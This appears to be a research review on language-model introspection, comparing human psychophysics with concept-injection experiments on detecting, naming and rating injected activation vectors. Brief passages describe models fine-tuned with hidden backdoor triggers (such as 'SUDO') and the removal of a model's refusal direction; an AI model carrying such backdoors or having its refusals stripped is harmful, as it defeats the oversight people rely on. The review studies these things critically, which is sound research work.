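The influence of the previous trial is more likely to matter for models. If a reviewer asks a model to rate ten pieces of code in one conversation, each rating might depend on the code before it. The reviewer could test for this by presenting the same code in several orders. A high correlation between successive ratings in one fixed order isn't enough to show it, because neighbouring pieces may be alike.

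### Ordered labels and real names

Absolute identification is an imperfect analogy for naming a concept or a type of flaw because its labels are ordered, so a listener who answers 7 for tone 8 is nearly right. The listener is in effect giving a rating, so the experiments show that people are better at one kind of ordinal report, relative judgment, than at another, absolute judgment.

Changing the labels to unordered words would not make the task a full test of naming. Stewart and Matthews consider tones called "deg", "rop" and so on. Listeners cannot add two steps to "rop", so they must first learn where it lies on an internal scale. Their answers would be categorical in form, but the tones would still vary along a single dimension, and listeners would presumably still confuse neighbouring tones.

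People name things very well when the things differ in many ways at once. In Miller's figures, loudness and pitch together gave 3.1 bits, more than either alone but well short of their sum of 4.8 bits. Irwin Pollack and Lawrence Ficks varied six properties of a sound, including its pitch, loudness, duration and direction, with five values for each, making 15,625 possible sounds. Listeners who rated each property separately transmitted 7.2 bits, equivalent to naming about 150 sounds without error. Each extra property made listeners judge the others less precisely but increased the total information transmitted.

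*Absolute Identification with Simple and Complex Stimuli* compares how people identify line lengths and letters. People can identify only a handful of line lengths but thousands of letters and words. The experimenters used a choice model to estimate from people's errors how far apart the items were psychologically. As the set grew, the estimated distances between line lengths shrank, as theories of limited capacity predict. The distances between letters grew, so people processed letters more efficiently when there were more to choose from.

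There are exceptions even on a single dimension. Miller noted that a musician with absolute pitch can accurately identify 50 or 60 pitches, and admitted that he could not explain why.

The human evidence therefore gives no general reason to expect naming to be worse than grading. It suggests that naming can be excellent when the answer draws on many independent features. If the answer draws on only one quantity, such as how large or how unusual something is, a person or a model can compare and grade but has almost no basis for naming. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so when a model fails to name something, it is useful to ask how many of those dimensions its answer draws on.

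*Bound by semanticity* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a trade-off between judging similarity and identifying individual items, which suggests why a system might lose detail that it needs for naming. With perfectly fine resolution, the system identifies every item but does no better than chance at judging which items are alike. With coarser resolution, it can generalise from one item to similar ones, but its chance of identifying one of n items handled at once falls roughly as 1/n for large n. The theory may explain why large vision-language models, like people, struggle with several objects at a time. It doesn't predict how well a model will name a single concept.

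### Sensing without naming

Memory research comes closer to the case of a model that notices something it cannot identify. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, studied the feeling of knowing an answer without being able to recall it. People tried to recall the answers to a series of questions, judged whether they would recognise each answer they could not recall, and then took a multiple-choice test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, Hart found that these judgments were relatively accurate at predicting which answers people would recognise.

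People could rank the answers they had failed to recall. This is more interesting than their recognising those answers, which is unremarkable because a four-option test has far fewer possible answers than recall. Nelson and colleagues found that the feeling of knowing also predicts how well people relearn a forgotten answer. The stronger the feeling was, the longer people searched before giving up, at least on questions for which they had offered no guess.

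This ranking may depend on how much partial information comes to mind, correct or not, rather than on direct access to the hidden answer. Koriat (1995) proposed this explanation for the feeling of knowing, and sorted general knowledge questions by how readily they prompted an answer and how often those answers were right. The feeling was stronger for questions that prompted answers more readily, regardless of whether people could later recognise the correct answer. Stronger feelings went with better recognition on questions that mostly prompted right answers, but the correlation was zero or negative on questions that mostly prompted wrong ones. (A question about the capital of Australia probably belongs to the latter group, because it makes many people think of Sydney.) Koriat concluded that people have no privileged access to their memories beyond what they can retrieve.

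A model's ratings could likewise depend on a misleading cue, such as the alarming wording of some flaw reports. A test would expose this only if it included questions where relying on the cue gives the wrong answer.

People in the tip-of-the-tongue state can report parts of a word they cannot yet recall. Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, read out definitions of rare words and asked people to supply the words. This produced several hundred cases in which someone felt on the verge of recalling the word but could not. Before the word came to them, they knew some of its letters, how many syllables it had and where the main stress fell, and they were more accurate the closer they were to recalling it. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) reports that people have the experience about once a week and find the word during it about half the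 time.

Some of this partial knowledge might be guesswork, since anyone who knows English can guess common endings. *Within word structure in the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon* (1975) tested this. The experimenters read definitions of four rare words to 259 undergraduates and collected 101 partial recalls. People recalled common clusters of letters at the ends of words more often than sophisticated guessing could explain. *What does a person in a "TOT" state know that a person* studied 56 people and found that they had correct partial information even when they said they did not know the word at all.

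People with a word on the tip of their tongue can sometimes give its first letter, which is a categorical report, or its number of syllables, which is an ordinal one. The tip-of-the-tongue results therefore don't favour one type of report over the other. They show that people who can't name something vary in how much they know about it, and some know a good deal. A model that fails to name a concept might likewise still know its general topic, which a test that accepts only the exact word would miss.

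Anne Cleary and others have studied recognition without identification. People study a list of words, then see fragments of words, or words flashed too briefly to read, and rate how likely it is that each word was on the list. Even when they cannot identify a word, they tend to rate it higher if it was on the list.

People can compare quantities even when their language lacks words for the exact numbers. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues tested speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with no words for exact numbers above five. They could judge which of two large groups had more dots nearly as well as French speakers, but had trouble with exact subtraction once the numbers went beyond four or five. In the same year Peter Gordon reported that speakers of Pirahã, whose few number words mean roughly "one", "two" and "many", matched small groups of objects well but became approximate with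 larger ones. The parallel with language models is weak, because a model that fails to name a concept usually has the word for it.

Psychologists also disagree about whether awareness comes in degrees. Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene asked people to rate how visible a word was when it appeared shortly after another target. The ratings bunched at the two ends of the scale, as if people had either seen the word or not. Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard let people develop their own categories for briefly flashed shapes and found that they used intermediate ones such as a "brief glimpse". The dispute matters for interpreting any rating scale, because an average of 5 out of 10 may mean that most answers were near 5, or that half were 0 and half were 10. In the second case, people are using the scale to report whether they detected something, and the average rises smoothly only because they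 detect it more often. The distribution of the ratings is usually enough to tell the two cases apart.

### Comparison in language models

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) applied psychophysical methods to small language models and found that a model can represent magnitudes in an orderly way and still fail to compare them. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice is a constant proportion of the magnitude, so someone who can just tell 10 from 12 can just tell 100 from 120. A logarithmic scale has this property because equal ratios cover equal distances on it.

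Cacioli gave the models short sentences containing numbers, durations or distances, and measured how far apart the activations were for every pair of magnitudes. In the two main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a logarithmic scale fitted these gaps better than a linear one for all three kinds of magnitude in all 16 later layers examined. For numbers in Llama's best layers, the logarithmic scale explained 83% to 88% of the variation, compared with 14% to 32% for the linear scale.

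The models then had to choose the larger of two magnitudes, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time on average. Some questions used plain digits, while others mixed formats, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight".

| Comparison | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in digits | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Numbers in mixed formats | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Durations | 47.9% | 47.1% |
| Distances | 49.7% | 50.0% |

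Llama's accuracy on mixed formats rose from 75% when the larger number was 5% greater to 89% when it was three times the smaller one. Its estimated threshold was a difference of about 20%, within the human range, but the confidence interval ran from 4% to 36%. A third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 83.9% on the same questions. Mistral scored 50% on digits because of a response bias: it always favoured the same position.

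A model can therefore have an orderly scale in its activations and still give incorrect ordinal reports. The version of Llama without instruction training had a logarithmic scale for numbers at least as clear as the trained version's, yet it scored 50% on the mixed-format questions because it could not follow the instruction to compare. Cacioli also shifted the activations along the direction that represented magnitude to see in which layers this changed the answers. In an early layer of Llama, the shift had about four times the effect of a shift in a random direction, but in the late layer where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had only 1.2 times the effect. A probe could thus detect magnitude clearly in a layer that has little influence on the model's comparisons, although shifting along a single direction might miss other ways the model uses that layer.

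The results for durations and distances are harder to interpret. The questions mixed units, as in "1 year" against "200 days", so the models had to convert before they could compare. Their activations did not make this easy, because equal magnitudes in different units were further apart than different magnitudes in the same unit. The models may be able to compare durations but not convert them. They were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their failures are weak evidence about the strongest current models. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if the activations depended on units, but did not run that test, which would have separated failed conversion from failed comparison.

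## Detecting an injected concept without naming it

When a model seems to notice something it cannot name, experimenters usually cannot check its answer because they do not know exactly what its activations contained. Concept injection avoids this problem by adding a vector that represents a known concept, such as bread, to the model's activations while it runs. The experimenter then asks whether the model detects anything and, if so, what. Both questions are about the same injection, and the experimenter knows the right answer to each.

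### How an injection works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the test with Anthropic's Claude models. He computed each vector by subtraction. To get one for bread, he asked the model to tell him about bread and recorded its activations at one layer just before the reply began. He then subtracted the average activations for many other words in the same prompt, which leaves the direction in which bread differs from words in general. To inject the concept, he multiplied this vector by a number, the injection strength, and added it to the activations at the same layer:

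h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations for one token, v is the concept vector and α is the strength. Real lists have thousands of numbers. In an example with two, activations of (3, 1), a concept vector of (0.5, −1) and a strength of 2 give (4, −1). The later layers then compute with the altered numbers. The prompt stays the same, so the model can detect the injection only from its activations or from the words it has already written in its answer.

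Injection strengths are not comparable between studies. Lindsey kept each vector at its natural length. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) set the length as a fraction of the activation it was added to, because the natural length grew about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41 of the study's main model, Google's Gemma-3-27B. A strength of 4 in one study may not disturb the model more than a strength of 0.2 in another.

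Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model writes its answer. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the answer as a success only if it is coherent, claims a detection, names the right concept, and makes the claim *before* mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes answers in which the model works out what happened from its own words. In one such answer, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as feeling like "my typical amphitheaters", and then changed its mind.

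Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. They therefore detected an injection at least that often. None of the Claude models in public use claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. Weaker injections often went unnoticed, and stronger ones dominated the answer, as when a model with "dust" injected described a faint speck of dust. Sometimes a model denied detecting anything but was plainly affected, as when one added that "the ocean remains calm".

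Some of Lindsey's controls suggest that a model may detect an injected vector without being able to name it. Opus 4.1 detected random vectors only when they were about as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then on only 9 of 100 trials. At strength 4, it detected reversed concept vectors (multiplied by −1) about as well as ordinary ones. But the names it gave for random and reversed vectors, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspected that the detections were genuine and the names made up. This is hard to confirm because nobody knows what a reversed vector, such as the one for "bread" multiplied by −1, represents.

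### Many detections, mostly apples

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald tested the split on a much larger scale in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at many layers and strengths. The main experiment included 61,575 trials with Qwen and 26,272 with Llama. The rates below exclude garbled and off-topic answers.

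| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Highest correct naming rate | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Detections claimed without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models could name any concept at all, so naming should be harder than detection even with a single signal. But when there are almost no false alarms, the single-signal formula predicts that nearly every detection should come with the right name. If wrong names hardly ever cross the criterion on empty trials, they should hardly ever cross it on injected trials either. No false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, so Qwen should have named at least 44% of concepts correctly at layer 30. It never named more than 13.9% correctly at any layer. An injection must therefore produce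 evidence that something is there without producing matching evidence for the concept's name.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple" and another 6% were "dog". Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses were on average more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected. These look like default answers, since Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word. Llama gives it only 0.01%, yet "apple" was its most common wrong guess too, and nobody has explained why.

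Lederman and Mahowald infer that the detector registers something unusual without identifying what it is. They argue that if content reached the guess, wrong names should resemble the injected concepts. The grading weakens this argument because the judge counted any related word as correct, including "weather" for lightning, so only unrelated names could be marked wrong. The low rate of correct naming is better evidence, especially under such lenient grading.

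Three further experiments tried to separate detection from naming. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald gave the models a hint. The standard conversation has the model reply "Ok." to the instructions, and they replaced this with the concept itself, such as "Bread." Naming improved more than detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gain in naming was from 6.1% to 23.8%, and its largest gain in detection was from 22.7% to 34.1%. For Llama, the largest gains were from 8.1% to 17.4% and from 28.7% to 36.5%. It isn't surprising that supplying the name helps with naming. More interestingly, neither model ever claimed a detection when it had apparently blurted out "Bread." but received no injection. An odd word in the conversation was not enough to produce a false alarm, though the models used it as a clue once an injection had occurred. (Without the hint, Qwen's detection peaked at 36.6% in this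 comparison, well below the 53.9% in the main experiment, for reasons that are unclear.)

In the second experiment, the injection stopped at the end of the question instead of continuing through Qwen's answer. Detection hardly changed, with no significant difference at four layers and only small differences elsewhere. Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at layers 50 to 90, but there was no significant difference at layers 20 to 40, which include the peak for detection. The results at the later layers are therefore fairly good evidence that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate abilities, while those at the earlier layers provide very little evidence of this.

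The third experiment measured how far into Qwen's answers the guesses appeared. Wrong names appeared after about 11 to 13 words. Right names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. When another model graded the answers word by word, the claim of detection usually came first, then wrong names, then right ones. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that Qwen outputs "apple" unless the injection has had time to steer it towards the right word. This is hard to reconcile with the second experiment, in which stopping the injection did not reduce naming at these same layers. Perhaps the disturbance left behind in the question is enough to steer Qwen.

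Lederman and Mahowald compare this to a 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. On this reading, the model detects an anomaly in its processing and then invents the content. The parallel is loose, because people's invented explanations tend to be plausible and "apple" is not.

### Does "yes" mean the model detected something?

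An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, which would inflate its detection rate. The usual control is to inject the same vectors while asking factual questions whose answer is obviously "no". Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald asked 20 such questions 750 times each and found little increase either. Of the 18 questions that Qwen answered "no" without an injection, only one showed a substantial rise in "yes" answers, to 22.7%. It asked whether Qwen had a special interest in fruits.

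But counting answers can hide a bias. Suppose an injection raises the logit of "yes" by 5 relative to "no". If "yes" starts 10 below "no", its probability rises from 0.005% to 0.7%, and the answers look the same as before. If it starts only 3 below, the same shift raises its probability from 5% to 88%. A factual question may therefore appear immune to the bias only because the model already gave "no" a very high probability.

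Studies that look at the logits disagree about whether injections raise "yes" on every question or mainly on the detection question. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that Victor Godet found injections into Mistral-22B raised "yes" by similar amounts for the detection question and for questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. Hahami and colleagues also found a "yes" bias in the small Llama 3.1 8B. But when Lederman and Mahowald read the probabilities at intermediate layers of their much larger models, injections mostly made "yes" less likely on factual questions. On the detection question, injections often multiplied the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" by 10 to 1,000, even in trials where the model went on to answer "no".

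Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma-3-27B detected easily and injected the difference between the two, once in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected both injections. The bias therefore cannot come only from some vectors pointing towards "yes", since a vector and its opposite would push a single "yes" direction in opposite ways. Still, any large enough disturbance could weaken a confident "no", whichever way it points.

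Questions that resemble the detection question are a harder test. Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen a transcript and asked whether *another* model had received an injection, while injecting Qwen itself. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" as often as it did about itself, so its detections at those layers are not trustworthy. Layer 30 at strength 6 did better on this test, but Qwen still claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials there, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3% of coherent answers. Qwen said "yes" to real injections more often than to either of these questions, but a good part of the raw detection rate at this setting could come from the question's format.

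Lederman and Mahowald once took the gap in detection between questions about Qwen and questions about another model as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They later lost confidence in this because the question about another model used a longer prompt, and similarly long prompts about Qwen also lowered detection at the early layers.

A model might also detect something real that isn't an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had distinguished injections from ordinary trials reasonably well, but they often reported these prompts as injections. They still could not separate the two when given a third answer for manipulation through the text. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be sensitive to irregularity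 in general. This would fit a detector that is insensitive to content, though a milder irregularity in the text produced no false alarms in the test with "Bread."

### Does the right name mean the model identified the concept?

Naming has its own confound, because a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" about anything. If the vector is still active when the model reaches "the thought is about", the model may write the right word without having identified the concept. This would inflate the naming rate, so the true gap between detection and naming would be larger than the gap in the raw scores.

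Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured the effect in models that accept images by keeping the injection and dropping the question about thoughts. They showed Gemma-3-27B a blank grey picture, injected one of 150 concepts, and asked what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was. In the control, they asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind. Gemma gave the exact concept word in 31.3% of trials when asked about thoughts and in 3.3% of the control trials. Since the injection was the same, its direct effect on word choice can't easily explain the difference. Gemma detected 44.7% of injections, so unlike Qwen3-235B, it named most of what it detected.

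The control is imperfect because "First word that comes to mind" may have strong default answers that compete with the injected word. These defaults also vary with the wording. Qwen3-235B's probability of answering "apple" is 97% for "Name a word" but 2.1% for "First word that comes to mind." Using several different control questions would give a safer baseline.

The result also did not extend to the other models. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61.3% of concept injections and 9.3% of random ones, but named only 3.3% of the concepts, compared with 8.7% when asked for the first word that came to mind. Qwen3.5-35B also named fewer concepts when asked about thoughts than when asked for the first word. Gemma's detection rate fell to 15.3% when the picture showed an unrelated object, and the rate at which it detected and correctly named the concept without claiming to see it fell from 34.7% to 2.7%.

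A second way is to remove the injection before asking anything. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation. Models store intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them when processing later ones, so traces of the injection remained after the experimenters switched it off. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

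Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, shuffled each time, and asked for the number of the injected one. Because the model answered with a digit, the injection couldn't produce a correct answer just by making a word like "bread" more likely. With the best of 24 prompts, the answers carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits, equivalent to telling about three concepts apart perfectly. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the times it was injected and "death" 89%, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

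So some information about content remains, at least in this model. But the experimenters read these choices from layer 62 of 64, because the signal weakened in the last layers before the output. A person talking to the model would have seen less of this information. Picking from nine options is also much easier than naming the concept without a list, so the result does not contradict the low naming rates in Qwen3-235B.

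The sharper disagreement is over whether the model recognises the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald object that a trace of the concept may persist and influence the choice without the model registering it as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and note that the answers carried the most information under a prompt where detection was at chance. But across the 24 prompts, those that helped detection also tended to help identification (a correlation of 0.68), as expected if both drew on a common ability. In two larger models the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.19, neither significant.

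### Inside the detector

Macar, Lindsey and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma-3-27B that produce each answer and changed them one at a time, using 500 concepts. To measure naming separately from willingness to say "yes", they began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model fill in the concept, a method they call forced identification. The model detected injections best when they were made in the middle layers, whereas forced identification kept improving towards the late layers.

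Macar and colleagues analysed the model with transcoders, separately trained approximations that break a layer's computation into many small features. Some of these, the "gate" features, are active by default and push the answer towards "no". Others, the "evidence carriers" in earlier layers, respond to injections and switch the gates off. Resetting the most important gates to the values they have without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, but reduced forced identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Copying gate values from an injected run into an ordinary one produced false detections in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore affect both detection and naming, but detection much more.

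The detector's yes-or-no decision may be blind to content even though some of the carriers it relies on are not. Some carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to things like interjections. Hundreds of thousands of carriers converge on a shared set of gates, so information about content can enter the detector and be lost before the decision, while a different route through later layers supplies the concept's name.

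Macar and colleagues also removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, on the theory that models learn in training to deny having thoughts. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which the model both detected the concept and named it correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms also rose, from 0% to 7.3%. Much of the rise in detection could be a shift in criterion. The new detection and false alarm rates give a d′ of 1.81. If the true false alarm rate was originally 0.1%, the original d′ was 1.85, and the model had become no more sensitive. If it was 1%, the original d′ was only 1.09. Deciding between these possibilities would take a great many trials without injections.

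A second intervention gives clearer evidence of improvement. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to add to Gemma's activations on every trial, then tested it on 100 new concepts. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and forced identification by 21.9, while false alarms stayed at zero. Gemma evidently had information about injections that it did not normally report.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a comparable division in three smaller models among attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The models had to say which of ten positions in a text had received an injection, or "none". Resetting 32 "gate heads" to their values without an injection made the models say "none" much more often, even when the one or two "router heads" in a later layer still carried the location. Zou and colleagues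 then combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3% to 5%. This supports the view that detecting an injection is separate from identifying it, but because the models reported only positions, the experiment doesn't show how a model names an injected concept.

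### What training changes

Training can improve a model's ability to name injected concepts. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injections and name the concepts, then tested them on 121 concepts absent from the training. Qwen 2.5 32B went from detecting 7.9% of injections to 95.5%, and named 71.2% correctly. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 90.8% and named 78.2%. None of the models reported an injection on clean trials. The vectors must therefore leave enough information in the activations to name most concepts, but the untrained models had no way to get it into their answers.

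A similar gap can appear without any injection. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The models could sometimes report whether they had a backdoor, even with no trigger present, but by default they could not state the trigger. As with injected concepts, reporting whether something is there means choosing between two answers, while naming it means choosing from a vast number.

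*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) offers another explanation, one that doesn't involve a content-blind detector. It attributes the failure to the "reversal curse", in which models that have learned a link in one direction tend to have trouble using it in the other. These models learn to go from the trigger to the behaviour, but the question requires them to go from the behaviour to the trigger. After further reinforcement learning, a model with the hidden trigger "SUDO" began to state it accurately.

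## Rating and comparing the strength of internal states

Experimenters who inject a concept into a model also choose the injection's strength, so they can check whether the model estimates the strength correctly as well as whether it names the concept. Hahami, Jain and Sinha did this in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, the December 2025 paper behind the conjecture that models can rate things they cannot name. They injected ten concepts into the small Llama 3.1 8B. The model detected and named the concept in 20% of trials, about as often as Lindsey's best Claude models, but scored close to chance when picking the concept from a list. Its accuracy reached 70% when classifying the injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong, compared with 25% for guessing.

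The two naming results seem inconsistent. If the model really identified a fifth of the concepts, it should have scored well above chance when choosing from a list, even if it guessed the rest. Some of its free answers may have been right only because the injection made it more likely to output the word.

### What the 70% figure measures

According to the paper's tables, the 70% score comes from the best of many combinations of settings. Hahami, Jain and Sinha used three strengths, 4, 9 and 16, for which the right answers were "weak", "moderate" and "very strong". No trial had "strong" as its right answer. Every trial in the best combination had a strength of 9, so the right answer was always "moderate", and a program that gave that answer every time would have scored 100%.

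If the internal state has the same strength in every trial, the trials cannot show whether a model is grading that strength. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees would be right in every 20-degree room. With only one possible strength, there are log2 1 = 0 bits of uncertainty for the answers to reduce, so the answers carry no information about strength even if they are all correct.

Choosing the best setting also inflates the score. If the model gave one answer for each of the ten concepts, a score of 70% means seven right answers. A model that answered "moderate" half the time, regardless of strength, would get at least seven right in about one setting in six, so a dozen settings at strength 9 would probably include at least one score of 70% or more.

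Across all settings, the model was right 18.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and a third for always answering "moderate". Incoherent answers counted as failures, and strong injections often garble a model's output, so the low score doesn't mean the model graded worse than a guesser. Its accuracy on coherent answers would be 25% if 27% of all answers were incoherent, and a third if 45% were.

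The percentage of exact answers is a poor test of an ordinal report. A model that rated the three strengths "weak", "moderate" and "strong" would rank them perfectly but still score only two thirds. The 70% score is no evidence that the ratings rose with strength, and checking whether they did would require the full confusion matrix.

### A shift towards "yes" on every question

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) dropped the rating test and the concept-naming task from *Detecting the Disturbance* when they revised the paper in March 2026. The revised paper therefore cannot show whether the model is better at rating strength than at naming concepts, but its controls are much stronger.

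In the yes/no test, the model read a short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", while the researchers added a vector to its activations for that sentence only. The model was then asked whether it had detected an injected thought in the sentence, and had to answer YES or NO. Without an injection, Llama leaned towards NO, with the logit of YES 3.96 lower. To allow for this, Hahami and colleagues counted a detection whenever the injection raised YES relative to NO. With the strongest injections at layer 0, the first layer, accuracy was 97.3%. However, the average rise was only 3.19, which would leave YES with a probability of about 32%, so a person talking to the model would probably have seen NO most of the time.

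The rise did not depend on the question's content. The same injections raised YES by 3.22 on factual questions with an obvious negative answer, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. After Hahami and colleagues subtracted the general shift, no evidence of detection remained.

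This applies to one small model, and Lederman and Mahowald did not find the same general shift in much larger models. But anyone who runs the yes/no test on a new model needs to repeat this control on the logits.

### Which of two sentences, and which of ten

A general shift towards "yes" can't improve a model's score on a comparison question, because "yes" isn't one of the answers. Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, such as 3 and 7, and asked which sentence had the stronger injected thought. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so that a preference for one position or one sentence would help on one trial and hurt on the other. They also subtracted any preference for "1" or "2" that the model had without an injection. The scores therefore measure the model's corrected logits, and its printed answers may have been worse.

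The best score was 83%, for strengths 3 and 7 at layer 3. At the same layer, the model scored 73% for strengths 2 and 6. From layer 15 onwards it averaged 47%, no better than chance. Choosing the best of many settings could have raised the 83% by only a few points, because each setting had 300 trials in each order.

Hahami and colleagues infer that the model has a graded sense of injection strength, partly because it compared strengths 3 and 7 more accurately than strengths 3 and 5. An all-or-none detector could produce the same result. If the model detects some injections and misses others, it should detect strength 7 more often than strength 5, and whenever it detects only the stronger injection, it will choose the right sentence.

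The two pairs with equal gaps give some support to this explanation. Under Weber's law, 2 against 6 should be easier than 3 against 7 because the ratio between the strengths is larger (3 versus about 2.3). Llama instead did ten points worse on 2 against 6, as one might expect if success depended mostly on detecting the stronger injection. A cleaner test of grading would use two injections that are each strong enough for the model to detect almost every time.

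The location test used ten sentences, one of which had an injection. Hahami and colleagues started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to supply the sentence number. They moved the injection through all ten positions, so a model that always gave the same number would have scored 10%. Llama scored 88% when the injection was at layer 2 with a strength of 5. For injections from layer 11 onwards, it scored at or below chance.

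The formula for transmitted information puts these results in a common unit, assuming that errors spread evenly over the wrong answers.

| Test | Best score | Guessing | Bits carried | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a strength that is always 9 | 70% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Stronger of two sentences | 83% | 50% | 0.34 | 1 |
| Injected sentence out of ten | 88% | 10% | 2.41 | 3.32 |

If the model had rated four equally common strengths with 70% accuracy, its answers would have carried 0.64 bits. The location answers carry nearly four times as much, equivalent to telling about five sentences apart without error.

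The location test yields more bits partly because it has more possible answers, so d′ is a fairer measure of the evidence behind each score. At layer 3, where both tests have results, the model located an injection of strength 5 in 76% of trials. With ten options, that corresponds to a d′ of 2.3, while a score of 83% on the two-way comparison corresponds to 1.35. If the evidence grew in proportion to injection strength, a strength gap of 4 would give a d′ of 1.84 and a comparison score of 90%.

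Llama therefore seems better at finding a disturbed sentence among undisturbed ones than at judging which of two disturbed sentences is more disturbed. The difference isn't conclusive, because only the location prompt explained what an injected thought was, but it is some evidence against the idea that graded questions are easier.

### Content, magnitude and place

The small Llama did best at locating injections, even though location is a categorical report with ten possible answers and no credit for a near miss. The results fit a divide between content and magnitude or place better than one between ordinal successes and categorical failures. Naming a concept requires the model to report what the injection was about, which Lederman and Mahowald's large models did for at most 14% of 821 concepts in their main experiment. To locate an injection, the model needs only some measure of how unusual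 each sentence's activations are, and can then choose the sentence with the highest value.

Hahami and colleagues found a plausible mechanism for this in the attention heads. In a five-sentence version of the test, with the injection at layer 2, all 32 heads in layer 3 increased their attention most to the injected sentence in every trial. In layers 20 to 31, the heads picked out the right sentence only 37% of the time on average, compared with 20% by chance.

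An answer took much longer to form. The researchers converted the activations at intermediate layers directly into a sentence number, which was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Meanwhile, successive layers gradually cancelled the disturbance. An injection at layer 20 would leave too few layers for an answer to form, which may be why the model fails with late injections. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the general machinery it uses to process ordinary text, not a special faculty for introspection.

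Other small models can locate injections too. *Introspection via localization*, a blog post, describes a similar test with five sentences. Accuracy rose above chance in models with around a billion parameters and improved steadily with size. Google's Gemma 3 27B was right on 98% of 50 trials with injections at layer 18 of 62, which is also fairly early.

Comments on the post raised doubts about what these models were locating. A reader repeated the test on Qwen 2.5 14B but asked about abstractness instead of injected thoughts, and the model identified the injected sentence as well or better. The vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so many of them may have made a sentence seem more abstract. When the post's author then asked "Which sentence do you prefer?", accuracy fell to chance, so an injection does not make the model choose the injected sentence whatever the question. But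 the model may identify that sentence by detecting an odd meaning in it, without any information that its activations were altered. If so, locating an injection still depends on its content, though the model does not have to put that content into words.

The high scores also depend on the concept. In Hahami and colleagues' test, scores reached 100% for some concepts, such as "illusions" at layer 1. Before running their location experiments, Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 of 1,000 concepts that each model had located best. They chose these concepts using separate texts, so luck did not inflate the results, but the reported accuracy is for the easier concepts.

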